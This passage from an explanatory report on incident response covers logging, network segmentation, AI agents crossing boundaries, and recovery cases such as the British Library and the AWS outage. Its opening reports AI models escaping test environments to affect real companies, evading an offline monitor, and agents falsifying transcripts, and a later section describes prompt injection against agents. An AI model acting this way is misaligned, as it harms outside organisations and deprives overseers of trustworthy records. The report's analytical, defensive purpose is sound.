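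Anthropic also ran several monitors on the three July incidents to see which would have caught them. The cyberattack filter normally blocks customers from using Claude for hacking. Auto mode checks each action before a coding agent carries it out. The offline monitor reads transcripts after the event.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack filter, share of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
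| Auto mode, share of actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | Missed (about 1% of actions flagged) | Caught (about 50% flagged) | Caught |

The filter would have ended all three runs almost immediately, but Anthropic doesn't use it during testing because it would also end legitimate tests. The offline monitor missed the most serious case because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half of the actions.

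However, hiding the reasoning from the monitor does not always work. The monitor caught the research model only because that model eventually wrote that it had caused harm, and it flagged nothing when given the model's actions alone. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught all three, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

New monitors that block attempts to escape a test environment reliably caught these behaviours. Anthropic built the monitors in response to the incidents, so this result is weaker evidence than if they had caught behaviours they were not designed for.

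### Why the receiving system's log is better evidence

A transcript helps explain why an agent chose an action, but it is poor evidence of what the action did. Opus 4.7 sent a command to delete a user's account and later said that it had probably deleted a real record. The company's database log could show whether it had. A package on PyPI can keep spreading after the run that uploaded it has ended, and only PyPI and the machines that installed it have records of that spread.

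The agent's record is also less independent. The reasoning in it is the agent's own account of itself, and an agent with enough access may be able to tamper with the rest of the record. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that investigators of another 2026 incident found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. An agent that breaks into another company may also be able to alter that company's logs, but it would have to compromise a second system, whose owner has no reason to protect the agent.

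The receiving system's log may show only a valid password and an internet address. From these, investigators could not tell that the visitor was an AI model or which of Opus 4.7's four runs took which actions. They could match the log entries to runs by time and address if they also had a log of the traffic leaving the test environment, kept where the agent cannot reach it. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly.

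### What it costs to log more

More detailed logs record more about everyone who uses a system. A log that shows which files an intruder opened also shows what the bookkeeper reads every day, and an agent's transcript may contain passwords or medical details that a user pasted in. Anyone who steals the logs gets all of this. Deleting them sooner protects people's privacy but leaves investigators with less evidence if an intrusion is discovered months later. Confidentiality also makes it harder for outsiders to check an inquiry. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript with light redactions but withheld the others in July to protect the organisations involved.

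More logging usually produces more alerts too. On the full log in Inam and colleagues' test, DeepLog raised 24 false alarms in about 48,000 one-second intervals, an error rate of 0.05 percent. At that rate, a server that is busy all day would produce 43 false alarms a day, and a company with 3,000 such servers would get about 130,000.

People who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes done this with automated warnings about flawed training environments, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

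## Limiting spread through modular design

Responders can use logs to see where an intruder has been, but to contain an incident they also need to know where the intruder could go next. That depends on which parts of the system can reach which others. The blast radius of a compromise is the set of parts it can reach from where it started. Designers can keep the blast radius small by making the system modular, with parts that interact only through a few defined interfaces.

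### Propagation cost

One measure of modularity is propagation cost, the share of all pairs of parts in which a change to one can affect the other, directly or through other parts. Each pair counts once in each direction, and each part is also paired with itself. Suppose the bicycle company's software has four parts. The website depends on the order program, which depends on the customer database, and the newsletter program stands alone.

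| Part that changes | Parts the change can affect | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Itself, the order program, the website | 3 |
| Order program | Itself, the website | 2 |
| Website | Itself | 1 |
| Newsletter program | Itself | 1 |

Four parts make 16 pairs (4 × 4). A change can spread in seven of them, so the propagation cost is 7/16, or 44 percent. If a programmer then makes the database check product names against the website, the three connected parts form a loop, and a change to any of them can affect the other two. The propagation cost rises to 10/16, or 63 percent, although the programmer added only one direct link.

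*Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006) compares Linux with Mozilla, a web browser whose code Netscape made public in 1998. In the first public version of Mozilla, a change to a randomly chosen file could affect about 17 percent of the files, compared with about 5 percent in a version of Linux of similar size. Later that year the developers redesigned Mozilla to make it more modular, and that share fell below 3 percent. Two products are too few to establish what makes software modular, but the redesign supports Leveson's view that engineers can usually choose how tightly coupled a system will be.

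Loops are common in large programs. Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2013), in *Hidden Structure*, mapped 1,286 releases of 17 applications, which they did not choose at random, and found that 70 to 80 percent had one dominant loop. In an early version of Mozilla, this loop contained 561 files, a third of the total. Another 448 files depended on it, so a change to any file in the loop could affect about 60 percent of the program. (The two papers count dependencies differently, so these figures don't match the 17 percent above.)

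The loops are also easy to overlook because their files are often scattered across many folders. Mozilla and a large commercial program had similar scores on a standard measure of direct links, 5.39 and 4.86, but the commercial program's largest loop contained only 3.5 percent of its files.

All these figures measure how far code changes spread, not how far an attacker can get. Mozilla ran as a single program, so malicious code in any file could normally read and alter all of the program's memory, even if few other files depended on that file. The redesign probably made the browser easier to understand and repair but did little to confine an intruder. Containment requires a boundary that the computer enforces, such as a firewall or a separate password.

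### A hundred parts in ten cells

In a fully connected system of 100 parts, an intruder who compromises one part can reach all 100. If the owner divides the system into ten isolated cells of ten parts each, the intruder can reach only ten. Responders can disconnect that cell and leave the other nine running.

If the owner then adds a file store that every part can read and write, an intruder in one cell can leave a malicious file there, and parts in the other nine cells may open it. The intruder again has a path to all 100 parts, although no cell connects directly to another. Isolation failed through a shared service in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, which a later section describes.

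The owner can keep most of the benefit by letting the parts read from the store but not write to it. A compromised part can then affect only its own cell, unless the intruder finds a flaw in the store. If the store is counted as a 101st part, this change lowers the propagation cost from 100 percent to about 11 percent. However, a compromised part can still steal any data it can read from the store.

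In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder advised designers to minimise the mechanisms that several users share and all depend on, because each is a possible path between users.

No generally accepted measure exists for how well a real network is divided. Dube (2026), in *How segmented is my network?*, proposes using the percentage of machine pairs that the network's rules forbid from communicating directly. A network's owner can estimate this percentage to within ten points by testing 97 random pairs, whatever the size of the network.

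The measure is simple but performs badly on the example above. With ten isolated cells, the rules forbid 90.9 percent of pairs. Adding the shared file store lowers this only to 89.1 percent, even though it increases an intruder's reach tenfold. Dube acknowledges that the measure ignores movement through intermediate machines. A small sample is also likely to miss a single mistake. If someone has left one connection open between two cells, a random sample of 97 of the 4,950 pairs has about a 2 percent chance of including it.

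*Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) offers a measure closer to what responders need. It averages, over all pairs of different machines, the probability that an attacker on one can reach the other within a set number of steps. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting from one machine to the file store and a 50 percent chance of getting from there to a second machine, that route has a 25 percent chance of success. Someone has to estimate these probabilities, though, and the result depends on what they assume about the attacker.

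### Least privilege and separate credentials

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user has only the permissions needed for the job. The bicycle company's newsletter program needs to read customers' email addresses but not to change their orders. Under this principle, an intruder who took over the program could read the addresses but couldn't change the orders. Saltzer and Schroeder added that the principle reduces the number of possible interactions among privileged programs, which makes the system less complex.

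Permissions tend to accumulate. A program gets extra rights during an emergency or a migration, and nobody removes them because something might stop working. Some permissions also let their holder grant further permissions. An account that can change another account's password effectively has all of that account's rights, though a list of its own permissions may not show this.

Separate credentials keep a stolen password from working elsewhere. In 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) searched an organisation's network for intruders at the organisation's invitation. It found none, but it did find that many workstations shared the same local administrator credentials and that nothing restricted remote logins with them (CISA, 2025). Anyone who learned the shared password could have logged in remotely to any of those workstations.

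Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen key can be used. An expiry time of one hour prevents someone from using a key found in an old backup, which might otherwise still work years later. But an intruder who remains on a machine can keep requesting new keys as that machine. The system that issues the keys is also a shared service, and anyone who takes it over may be able to issue a key for any account.

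### Dividing the network

Network segmentation uses firewalls or similar controls to limit which machines can communicate. A company might let its web server contact the order server but not the payroll server. Micro-segmentation sets these rules for each application or small group of machines, so even two servers in the same room may be unable to exchange data.

Most research on segmentation uses models of networks instead of real attacks. In *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021) used data from a university and a care organisation to work out which machines could communicate with and without micro-segmentation. For the university, they also combined the firewall rules with a scan for known vulnerabilities to map the routes an attacker could take.

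Micro-segmentation improved measures of exposure and resistance to attack by 60 to 90 percent. It cut the number of ways to exploit the network's vulnerabilities by 99 percent and doubled the number of machines an attacker had to compromise in sequence to reach a target. If each step had a 50 percent chance of success, for example, going from two steps to four would reduce the attacker's overall chance from 25 percent to about 6 percent.

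These results probably overstate the benefit for a typical company. Basta and colleagues compared micro-segmentation with a network in which every internal machine could contact every other, but many companies already have some internal barriers. One of the four researchers worked for ditno, which sells micro-segmentation. The model also assumes that firewalls enforce the rules correctly, but in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, some environments that were supposed to have no internet access reached real companies.

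Other work also suggests that segmentation limits an attacker's spread. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) modelled the connections among an organisation's users, machines and applications. In the model, an attacker could initially compromise more than half of the machines, but far fewer after the researchers segmented the network and strengthened individual machines. Dube also reviews an experiment in which firewalls between zones reduced an attacker's movement during a simulated attack. Most real networks are only partly segmented, however, and the experiment does not show how much protection that provides because it compared only an undivided network with a divided one.

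An intruder who follows a permitted route with a valid password breaks none of these rules. The control systems of a water plant, for example, usually sit behind a buffer zone, but engineers need some way through it. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a 2024 exercise in which the agency's red team (staff who play the attackers) crossed an organisation's buffer zone and then took over its whole domain, the central system that manages accounts and permissions.

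### Two red-team exercises in 2026

Simulated attacks test an organisation's actual segmentation and permissions together. In August 2026, CISA described two that it had run at the same time with similar methods, one against a government body and one against a water utility, both at the organisations' request. According to Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, the red team took over the domain and reached cloud systems in both organisations.

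At the government body, the red team found a web application that still had its default password and used the application to send convincing phishing emails to employees, which gave the team access to four workstations. A badly configured certificate service then let an ordinary user request certificates in other people's names, including administrators'. The team reached every sensitive business system it had targeted. It also read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed the intrusion, and nobody had. In users' home folders, the team found cloud keys with no expiry date.

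The water utility responded much faster. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that three employees opened malicious files and that staff isolated their workstations within 2, 10 and 20 minutes. Before the last workstation was offline, the red team had copied the directory of the organisation's users, groups and computers. Utility employees then deliberately gave the team a foothold with an ordinary user's permissions, and the exercise continued from there.

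Trout's *A Water Utility Caught CISA's Red Team in Two Minutes* describes how the team then found the password of a service account (an account for a program, not a person) in a plain text file. The account had broad rights over one of the servers that run the domain and controlled almost 1,000 other accounts. The team used this access to take over the domain without exploiting any software flaws.

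The team also found a workstation with a saved connection file whose name identified an employee with access to the industrial control network. The only way into that network was through a jump server, a protected machine that users must log in to first. The team logged in with a password meant for a file transfer service, and the server did not require a second factor, such as a code from a phone. WaterISAC credits the utility with blocking an attempt to reach its control network, but by then the team could already see that network from the jump server. They got no further because the server blocked outgoing internet connections, which prevented their software from communicating with them, and because an alert led staff to quarantine the machine.

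The team could not get into the utility's cloud accounts that required a second factor. But a disabled account still owned an application with permission to read and send email for everyone in the organisation. The team re-enabled that account and could then read every employee's mailbox from the public internet.

Paganini attributes the different outcomes entirely to detection and response. Trout, which sells access controls for industrial networks, concludes that access was the utility's weak point. Each explanation fits a different stage of the exercise. Fast isolation cut off the first three workstations, but once the team had a foothold, excessive permissions let it cross most of the organisation's boundaries. The exercises covered only two organisations, with a second start at only one, so they can't show how much each control contributes in general.

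### Cells and sandboxes

Some online services use a cell-based architecture. The owner runs several complete copies of the service, called cells, each with its own servers and database, and assigns every customer to one cell. With ten equal cells, a fault or compromise in one affects about a tenth of the customers.

The cells still share a component that directs each customer to the right cell, and often a login system. They also usually run identical software, so a flaw that lets an intruder into one cell exists in the others. A bad update can damage all of them at once, unless engineers install it in one cell first and wait to see what happens. Features that connect customers in different cells, such as messaging, create new paths between the cells.

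A sandbox applies the same idea inside a single computer by confining a program, or part of one, to certain files, memory and functions. Firefox relies on dozens of outside libraries to display fonts, images and video, and these libraries are a frequent source of security flaws. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (2020) describes how developers began to put individual libraries in separate sandboxes, with only a modest effect on speed. An attacker who takes over the font library then has to break out of its sandbox before attacking the rest of the browser.

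Firefox still has to use the results that a sandboxed library returns. If it accepts a false length or memory address without checking it, a compromised library can exploit the error to escape the sandbox. The developers therefore built a tool that makes the compiler reject code that uses such values unchecked. This is more reliable than expecting programmers to remember every check, but they still have to write each check correctly.

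Hardware can also provide a boundary. Herr and colleagues recommend reserving processor cores for critical tasks or moving riskier functions to separate chips. They cite Amazon's Nitro system, which handles network routing and storage on dedicated chips.

### What extra boundaries cost

Someone has to write and maintain the rules for every boundary. With ten cells, the owner has to make 90 decisions about what each cell may send to the nine others. If each of the 100 parts has its own boundary, the number rises to 9,900. Most of these decisions will be to allow nothing, but an unnecessary permission leaves a path for an incident to spread, and a missing one can break a program that people rely on.

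Splitting a program also turns calls within one machine into messages across a network, which can arrive late, twice or not at all. If a request has to pass through 50 services, each independently available 99.9 percent of the time, it will fail about 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for a single program as reliable as one of those services. Engineers can reduce these failures with spare copies and stored results, but these add more parts that can fail.

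Companies that adopted microservices, an architecture in which many small programs each do one job, had these problems on a large scale. Adam Gluck of the ride-hailing company Uber wrote in *Introducing Domain-Oriented Microservice Architecture* (2020) that the company had about 2,200 critical microservices. Engineers sometimes had to work through about 50 services across 12 teams to find the cause of one problem. The engineers in Sillito and Kutomi's study had similar difficulty with layered software.

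Uber grouped its services into 70 domains rather than going back to a single program. Each domain had a single entry point for outside requests, so that teams had fewer interfaces to understand. This is one company's account of its own system, with no controlled comparison, but Uber had little reason to exaggerate its difficulties.

Dividing responders into separate teams can also slow a response. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the government body in CISA's exercises had several security teams that used different monitoring tools, didn't see one another's alerts and didn't talk to one another. An intruder could therefore move between areas that different teams watched without any team seeing the whole attack. Responders need to see across boundaries that an intruder can't easily cross, but a tool that gives them this view is a shared service that needs strong protection, especially if it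 also lets them act on every machine.

The case for a few strong boundaries is stronger than the case for as many as possible. In the example, ten cells cut an intruder's reach by 90 percent. Dividing the system further can cut it by at most another 9 percentage points and requires many more rules. The shared data platforms in the hospital research are consistent with this view, but whether such a platform helps containment depends on what each hospital can write to it and whether anyone monitors it.

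### How AI agents cross boundaries

An agent is useful largely because it can work across otherwise separate systems. The bicycle company might give an agent access to customer email, the order database and the website so it can answer a complaint, issue a refund and correct a product description. The firewall may block the website's server from contacting the order server, but the agent still connects them through tools the owner has approved.

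An attacker may be able to misuse these systems without breaking into any of them, by hiding instructions in a customer's email. This is called prompt injection. If the agent follows instructions to issue a refund, it uses its own valid permissions, and the refund is recorded in the order database like any other from that agent.

A company could disconnect the machine that runs an AI agent, but that may not stop everything the agent has started. The agent may have scheduled a task on another service or passed work to a second agent. Someone may also have copied one of its access tokens, which other systems will accept until it expires or an administrator revokes it. If the agent uses a token that an employee has delegated to it, responders have to separate the agent's actions from the employee's. Disabling the employee's whole account would stop the employee's work as well as the agent's.

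Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that isolating a single machine may not contain an AI agent with access to many tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov. They wanted more work on revoking credentials and on containment based on what an agent has permission to do. The workshop collected informed opinions from more than 400 people in government, industry, universities and other organisations, but did not test any of these measures. NIST plans to update its incident response guide for AI systems.

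Least privilege still works for agents, provided the owner counts every tool as a connection. In the 100-part system, an agent that can read and write in all ten cells restores the path to every part, just as the shared file store did. If it can read in all ten but write in only one, a compromise that starts in another cell can spread only to the cell the agent can write to, affecting at most 20 of the 100 parts. The agent could still copy confidential data from all ten cells into that one, so the owner also needs to limit what the agent can read.

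Such limits make the agent less useful, so the owner has to decide which tasks justify wider access. An agent that issues refunds may need write access to the order database, but the company can cap the value of those refunds. It can also give the agent a separate token for each job that expires when the job ends. Responders can then revoke the refund token without interrupting the agent's other work or cutting off employees' accounts. They can do this quickly only if someone has kept a list of the agent's tokens, tools and scheduled tasks.

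## Restoring software to a state that can be trusted

Recovery was fairly simple for the bicycle company, which restored two servers from Thursday evening's backup. A company with 3,000 servers must follow the same steps, but each step requires knowledge that large companies often lack.

### From dating the compromise to reconnecting

Responders need the date of the compromise first, because it determines which backups are safe. At the bicycle company, the intruder broke into the file server early on Friday but did not reach the order server until Saturday. The order server's Friday backup was also clean, so using it would have kept a day's orders. But those orders would have referred to invoices missing from the file server, which was restored to Thursday. An administrator can sort this out by hand for two servers, but with 3,000, each may have its own date of compromise, and the restored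 copies still have to be consistent with one another.

Perry, O'Connor and colleagues, in *Recovery and Aftermath*, draw on Google's experience of recovering from attacks. They suggest searching old monitoring data for a point where something changed. That point gives only a minimum number of backups to skip, since the intruder may have arrived earlier. If nobody can establish when the intruder made changes, the owner may have to rebuild large parts of the system from scratch.

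The next step is to choose a known-good state. Backups copy an intruder's changes along with everything else, and companies overwrite old backups to save space. If a company keeps 90 days of them, it would have no clean backup in at least half of Mandiant's espionage cases, where the median dwell time was 122 days. Standard system images, which companies use to set up new machines, have a different problem. An image may be free of the intruder's files and still contain the flaw that let the intruder in. (For a trained model, the known-good state is an earlier checkpoint, which the next section covers.)

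To restore a compromised machine, responders can delete the malware they have found or reinstall everything. Perry and colleagues usually prefer reinstalling, because responders may have missed some malware. They also warn that an intruder may have altered the tools used for recovery. If the server that configures new laptops is compromised, every laptop it sets up may be compromised too, so responders have to rebuild that server first, on a separate network.

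Build servers create even more work. If an intruder altered a library on one, responders have to trace every program built with it and everywhere those programs went. A server that builds 200 programs a day would produce 24,400 programs to check in 122 days. Reproducible builds make the checking easier, but responders still need a list of the programs. Even a rebuild may fail to remove an intruder, as it did in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

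Responders then replace credentials, starting with those for administrators' accounts, accounts known to be stolen and accounts that open sensitive systems. Programmers often leave keys in source code or settings files, and Perry and colleagues advise replacing any key the intruder could have read, even without proof that the intruder read it. If a company has 3,000 servers with five credentials each and its list of those credentials is 99 percent complete, 150 old credentials will still work after responders replace everything on the list. Replacing a credential also breaks any program that nobody knew was using it.

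Restoring data is harder than reinstalling programs because good and bad changes may be in the same records. In one of Perry and colleagues' scenarios, an intruder spends more than a month taking two cents from every transaction. If the company handles a million transactions a day, the intruder would take $600,000 in 30 days and leave 30 million records to correct. Restoring a backup from before the thefts would erase the fraudulent changes, but also every genuine sale made since.

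Before reconnecting the rebuilt machines, responders need to fix the original flaw on every other machine that has it. They also need to consider whether the intruder is watching. Perry and colleagues describe a team that doesn't know how an attack began and takes six compromised servers offline to rebuild them. An intruder on a seventh server would notice and might destroy everything they could still reach.

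### Services that wait for one another

A company also has to reconnect its services in the right order, because many can't start until others are running.

| Service | Needs running first | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Name directory (finds other services on the network) | Nothing | 10 minutes |
| Key store (holds encryption keys) | Name directory, login service | 20 minutes |
| Database | Name directory, key store | 3 hours |
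| Login service | Database | 30 minutes |
| Website | Login service, database | 1 hour |

The administrator starts the name directory and then gets stuck. The key store needs the login service to check who is requesting a key, the login service needs the database to look up accounts, and the database needs the key store to decrypt its files, so none of the three can start first. Nobody had noticed this loop because the company had always restarted one service at a time, while the other two were running.

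One solution is an emergency key, kept on paper in a safe, that opens the key store without the login service. The administrator can then start the key store, the database, the login service and the website in that order. The restart takes five hours, and extra staff can't shorten it much because each service has to wait for the one before it. The emergency key is another powerful credential that the company has to protect, and to replace after use.

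In a larger company, a loop of dependencies may run through 20 services that belong to different teams, none of which knows the whole loop. A list of dependencies would reveal it, but the list goes out of date whenever a programmer adds a connection. The most reliable test is to shut down a copy of the whole system and try to restart it, but companies rarely do this because it is expensive.

### The British Library's three-year recovery

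On 28 October 2023, the Rhysida ransomware gang encrypted or destroyed many of the servers at the British Library, the UK's national library, after copying about 600 gigabytes of files. The library did not pay a ransom. Its report *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) is an unusually frank account of the attack and the first months of recovery.

Investigators found signs of an intruder in the library's systems late on 25 October, but they could not be certain when or how the gang got in because it had destroyed too much evidence. Early on 26 October, monitoring software blocked some suspicious activity. Staff searched the logs, found nothing obviously malicious, reset the password of the account involved and unblocked the account later that day. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, concluded in its *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025) that the attack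 escalated because an administrator account had no second login factor.

By December 2023, the library had confirmed that it had usable backups, but it lacked working servers to restore them to. Many of its older programs could not return in their previous form because the vendor no longer supported them or they would not run on modern, secure servers. These included the main library system, which handled cataloguing, access to the collection and loans between libraries. Email, finance and payroll ran in the cloud and continued as normal.

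The library had so many old systems partly because it was formed from several institutions in the 1970s and had absorbed others since. In 2013 it also took on the job of collecting websites, ebooks and electronic journals. This used up money, so it kept some older programs longer than it had intended.

The British Library blames the layout of its network for how far the attackers got and its old software for how long recovery took. Interconnection therefore made the damage worse, but the age of the software seems to have done more to prolong the recovery. Complexity still played a part, because managers worried that nobody understood the systems, and how the library's services combined, in enough detail to make good decisions about what to restore, replace or retire.

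The British Library restored a searchable catalogue on 15 January 2024, but the full rebuild fell behind. The 18-month programme it had approved in December 2023 should have ended in mid-2025. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025) reports that recovery was taking longer than expected because of the scale of the work. Satisfaction with its reading rooms was 88 percent in 2024/25, compared with 97 percent in the last full year before the attack.

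In November 2025, British Library staff were still restoring temporary versions of services while they rebuilt the underlying systems, according to *Restoring our services* (British Library, 2025). The library launched a new catalogue that December, though its catalogue of archives and manuscripts was still an interim one (British Library, 2025). Its online thesis service returned on 8 July 2026 (British Library, *News and updates*).

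The UK Web Archive, which holds millions of old web pages, returned on 26 October 2026, nearly three years after the attack. The British Library's *UK Web Archive restored* (2026) explains that staff had recovered the data but then had to build new access systems from scratch. When the archive returned, users still could not search anything archived since December 2022, and only three of the six libraries that share the archive offered it in their reading rooms.

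The cost of the British Library's recovery is hard to establish. *British Library to burn through reserves to recover from cyber attack*, on Today in the Markets, is apparently a copy of a Financial Times story. It gives an early estimate of £6 million to £7 million for rebuilding, about ten times the £600,000 ransom. *Key resilience lessons*, by Databarracks, which sells recovery services, puts the total at £7 million or more.

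The British Library's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023/24* (2024) lists a much smaller figure for the first five months, with £0.6 million of extra costs directly due to the attack by the end of March 2024. Most of the rebuilding was still to come. The library also spent £1.8 million less than planned on salaries because it paused recruitment, and £0.8 million less on acquisitions, mostly because staff could not use the systems for buying printed material.

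The British Library's later spending is hard to attribute to the attack. In December 2025 the library awarded a £2.4 million contract for a new system to collect and preserve digital material, according to its *002604 Digital Preservation Repository* (2025). But it had set aside money for new infrastructure before the attack, so it would have paid for some of the modernisation anyway.

The delay may also have had causes other than old software. The technology department was already short of staff, the attackers deliberately destroyed servers, and the library chose to modernise as it rebuilt. Queens Public Library in New York restored nearly all its services less than three weeks after a ransomware attack on 4 November 2026, according to *Queens Public Library restores most services nearly 3 weeks after ransomware attack* (Heyward, 2026). This shows that a library can recover from ransomware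 far faster, but the two attacks may have done very different amounts of damage, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of old software.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Recovery can take a long time even without an attacker, lost data or old software. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage in northern Virginia that began with the database service DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. One program regularly wrote plans for which addresses to use, and three copies of a second program, running independently for reliability, applied them.

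On 19 October, one of the three copies checked that its plan was current and then ran into long delays. Meanwhile, another copy applied a newer plan and began deleting old ones. The delayed copy then overwrote the newer plan with its own outdated one, which the other copy deleted. This left DynamoDB with no addresses, and the automation could not repair the record. Perrow's warning that redundancy adds complexity fits this case, since a single copy could not have interfered with itself in this way.

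| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB loses its addresses |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the problem |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the addresses |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit new work and begin restarting the overloaded server managers |
| 5:28 a.m. | The managers regain control of all physical servers |
| 10:36 a.m. | New virtual servers get their network settings at normal speed |
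| 1:50 p.m. | The virtual server service recovers fully |
| 2:20 p.m. | AWS counts the event as over |

Engineers fixed the original fault in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted another 11 hours and 55 minutes, or 82 percent of the total. Some customers' data warehouses were unavailable until the following morning.

Most of the delay came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Its management software has to check in with every physical server every few minutes to keep a lease on it, and these checks depended on DynamoDB. Leases gradually expired while DynamoDB was down. Virtual servers already running kept working normally, but EC2 could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

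When DynamoDB returned, the managers tried to renew all the leases at once. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each failed attempt went back into the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse. Its engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several remedies before finding that restarting the managers cleared the queues.

EC2 could then start virtual servers again, but the system that sends them their network settings had hours of delayed updates to work through. Automated health checks marked new machines unhealthy if their connections were not yet working, and removed them from service until they passed a later check. Repeatedly removing and returning machines overloaded the health checks, and the automation began to take working capacity out of service. Engineers switched off this automatic removal at 9:36 a.m.

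AWS attributes the failed lease renewals to the large number of physical servers, which makes this a rare case where size directly prevented recovery. The same software might have recovered unaided in a smaller region, because the managers could have renewed every lease before the attempts timed out. The dependence on DynamoDB was already known. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, a DynamoDB failure in September 2015 also affected other services in the region.

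AWS has said it will fix the original error, regularly test how the managers recover, and make the network system accept less work when its queue is long. The last two measures would also help AWS recover from other faults, including ones nobody has thought of.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Nathan Bronson and colleagues named this kind of problem in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), which drew on outages at Facebook. In a metastable failure, a trigger overloads a system, and the overload continues after the trigger has gone, usually because the overloaded system generates extra work.

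Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and customers' programs send it 700. A program that gets no answer within a second tries again, up to three attempts in total. The server then freezes for ten seconds. Every program starts retrying, so the load rises to 2,100 requests a second. When the server resumes, it has a long queue of requests that have already timed out. It works at full speed but answers too late, so the programs keep retrying and the load stays at 2,100.

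The freeze is over and nothing is broken, but the server will not recover on its own. Engineers have to cut new requests below about 333 a second, so that three attempts at each total less than 1,000 a second. They can also restart the server to clear the queue, then let customers back gradually. If customers had been sending only 300 requests a second, the server would have recovered from the same freeze without help.

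Bronson and colleagues call a system vulnerable if it works normally but a trigger could push it into this state. The server in the example is vulnerable at 700 requests a second. Owners often run systems this way on purpose, because keeping two thirds of a server's capacity idle is expensive. They argue that engineers tend to blame the trigger for such an outage when they should look for what sustained it, since many triggers can produce the same failure.

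*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), by Lexiang Huang and colleagues, identifies 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations from public incident reports. Retries helped to sustain more than half of them. The paper also attributes to metastable failures at least 4 of 15 major outages over a decade at AWS, a very experienced operator. Companies choose which outages to write about, so these numbers cannot be used to estimate how common metastable failures are overall.

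AWS does not use the term for the 2025 outage, but the lease queue fits the definition because it kept the managers overloaded after DynamoDB had recovered. The backlog of network settings fits less clearly, because that system was slow but still making progress.

Metastable failures also complicate recovery from attacks. If responders disconnect a large part of a system and then reconnect it all at once, the returning machines may overload the systems they depend on. Reconnecting them in small groups avoids this but leaves customers without service for longer.

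### Undoing the attack and keeping everything else

Restoring a backup discards legitimate work along with the intruder's changes. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to avoid this with three systems that undo an attack selectively.

Taesoo Kim and colleagues described the first, Retro, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010). Retro keeps saved versions of files and a record of activity much like a provenance graph. Suppose an intruder adds an account to a server's password file at 3 a.m. At 9 a.m., the administrator adds an account for a new employee to the same file, and the employee logs in an hour later. Repair then goes as follows:

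1. The administrator identifies the intruder's change as unwanted.
2. Retro returns the password file to its state just before 3 a.m.
3. It skips the intruder's change and repeats the administrator's, so the new employee's account reappears.
4. It checks whether the 10 a.m. login would have received the same answer from the repaired file. It would have, so Retro leaves that login and everything that followed from it alone.

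Without step 4, Retro would have to repeat every action since 3 a.m. that had any connection to the password file, which could be nearly every action on a busy server.

Warp, from Ramesh Chandra and colleagues' *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (2011), applies the idea to websites. An administrator can use Warp to apply a security fix retroactively, without having to find the attack. Warp reruns old requests that used the faulty code, and if the fixed code produces a different result, it corrects the database and whatever depended on the old result. It also records what users typed and clicked in their browsers, so it can repeat their genuine edits on the corrected pages. The site can stay online during the repair.

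*Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes Aire, a system for recovering from attacks that spread from one service to another. Each service repairs its own records and sends the others messages identifying which of its past requests to cancel or change. A service that is offline receives these messages when it returns, so the others can continue their repairs without waiting for it.

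| System | Tested on | Cost in normal use | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retro | Ten attacks on Linux machines: two real, two devised as hard cases, six from earlier research | Programs took 35 to 127% longer | 4 to 150 GB a day |
| Warp | Common kinds of attack on the software that runs Wikipedia | 24 to 27% fewer requests handled | 2 to 3.2 GB a day |
| Aire | Four attacks across linked web services, one based on a Facebook flaw | 19 to 30% more processor time | 6 to 9 KB per request |

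Retro often repaired the machine without help from a user, and Warp needed little help. But researchers prepared the software and chose the attacks, so the tests show that selective repair is possible but give little indication of how often it would succeed in a real company.

This overhead helps to explain why selective repair has remained mostly a research topic. A company has to incur it every day, before it knows whether it will have an incident. Even at Retro's lowest overhead, 3,000 fully loaded servers would need about 1,050 more to do the same work. Each machine would also need 0.5 to 18 terabytes of log storage to cover a dwell time of 122 days.

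Retro also needs the operating system's kernel and its own records to be intact, so it cannot repair a machine if the intruder took over the kernel. Aire can follow an attack only through services that also run Aire, so many separate companies would have to adopt it. None of these systems can recall a stolen file or a delivered parcel. When repair changes something a person relied on, such as a price a customer saw before ordering, someone has to decide what that person would have done instead.

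### Selective repair or a full rebuild

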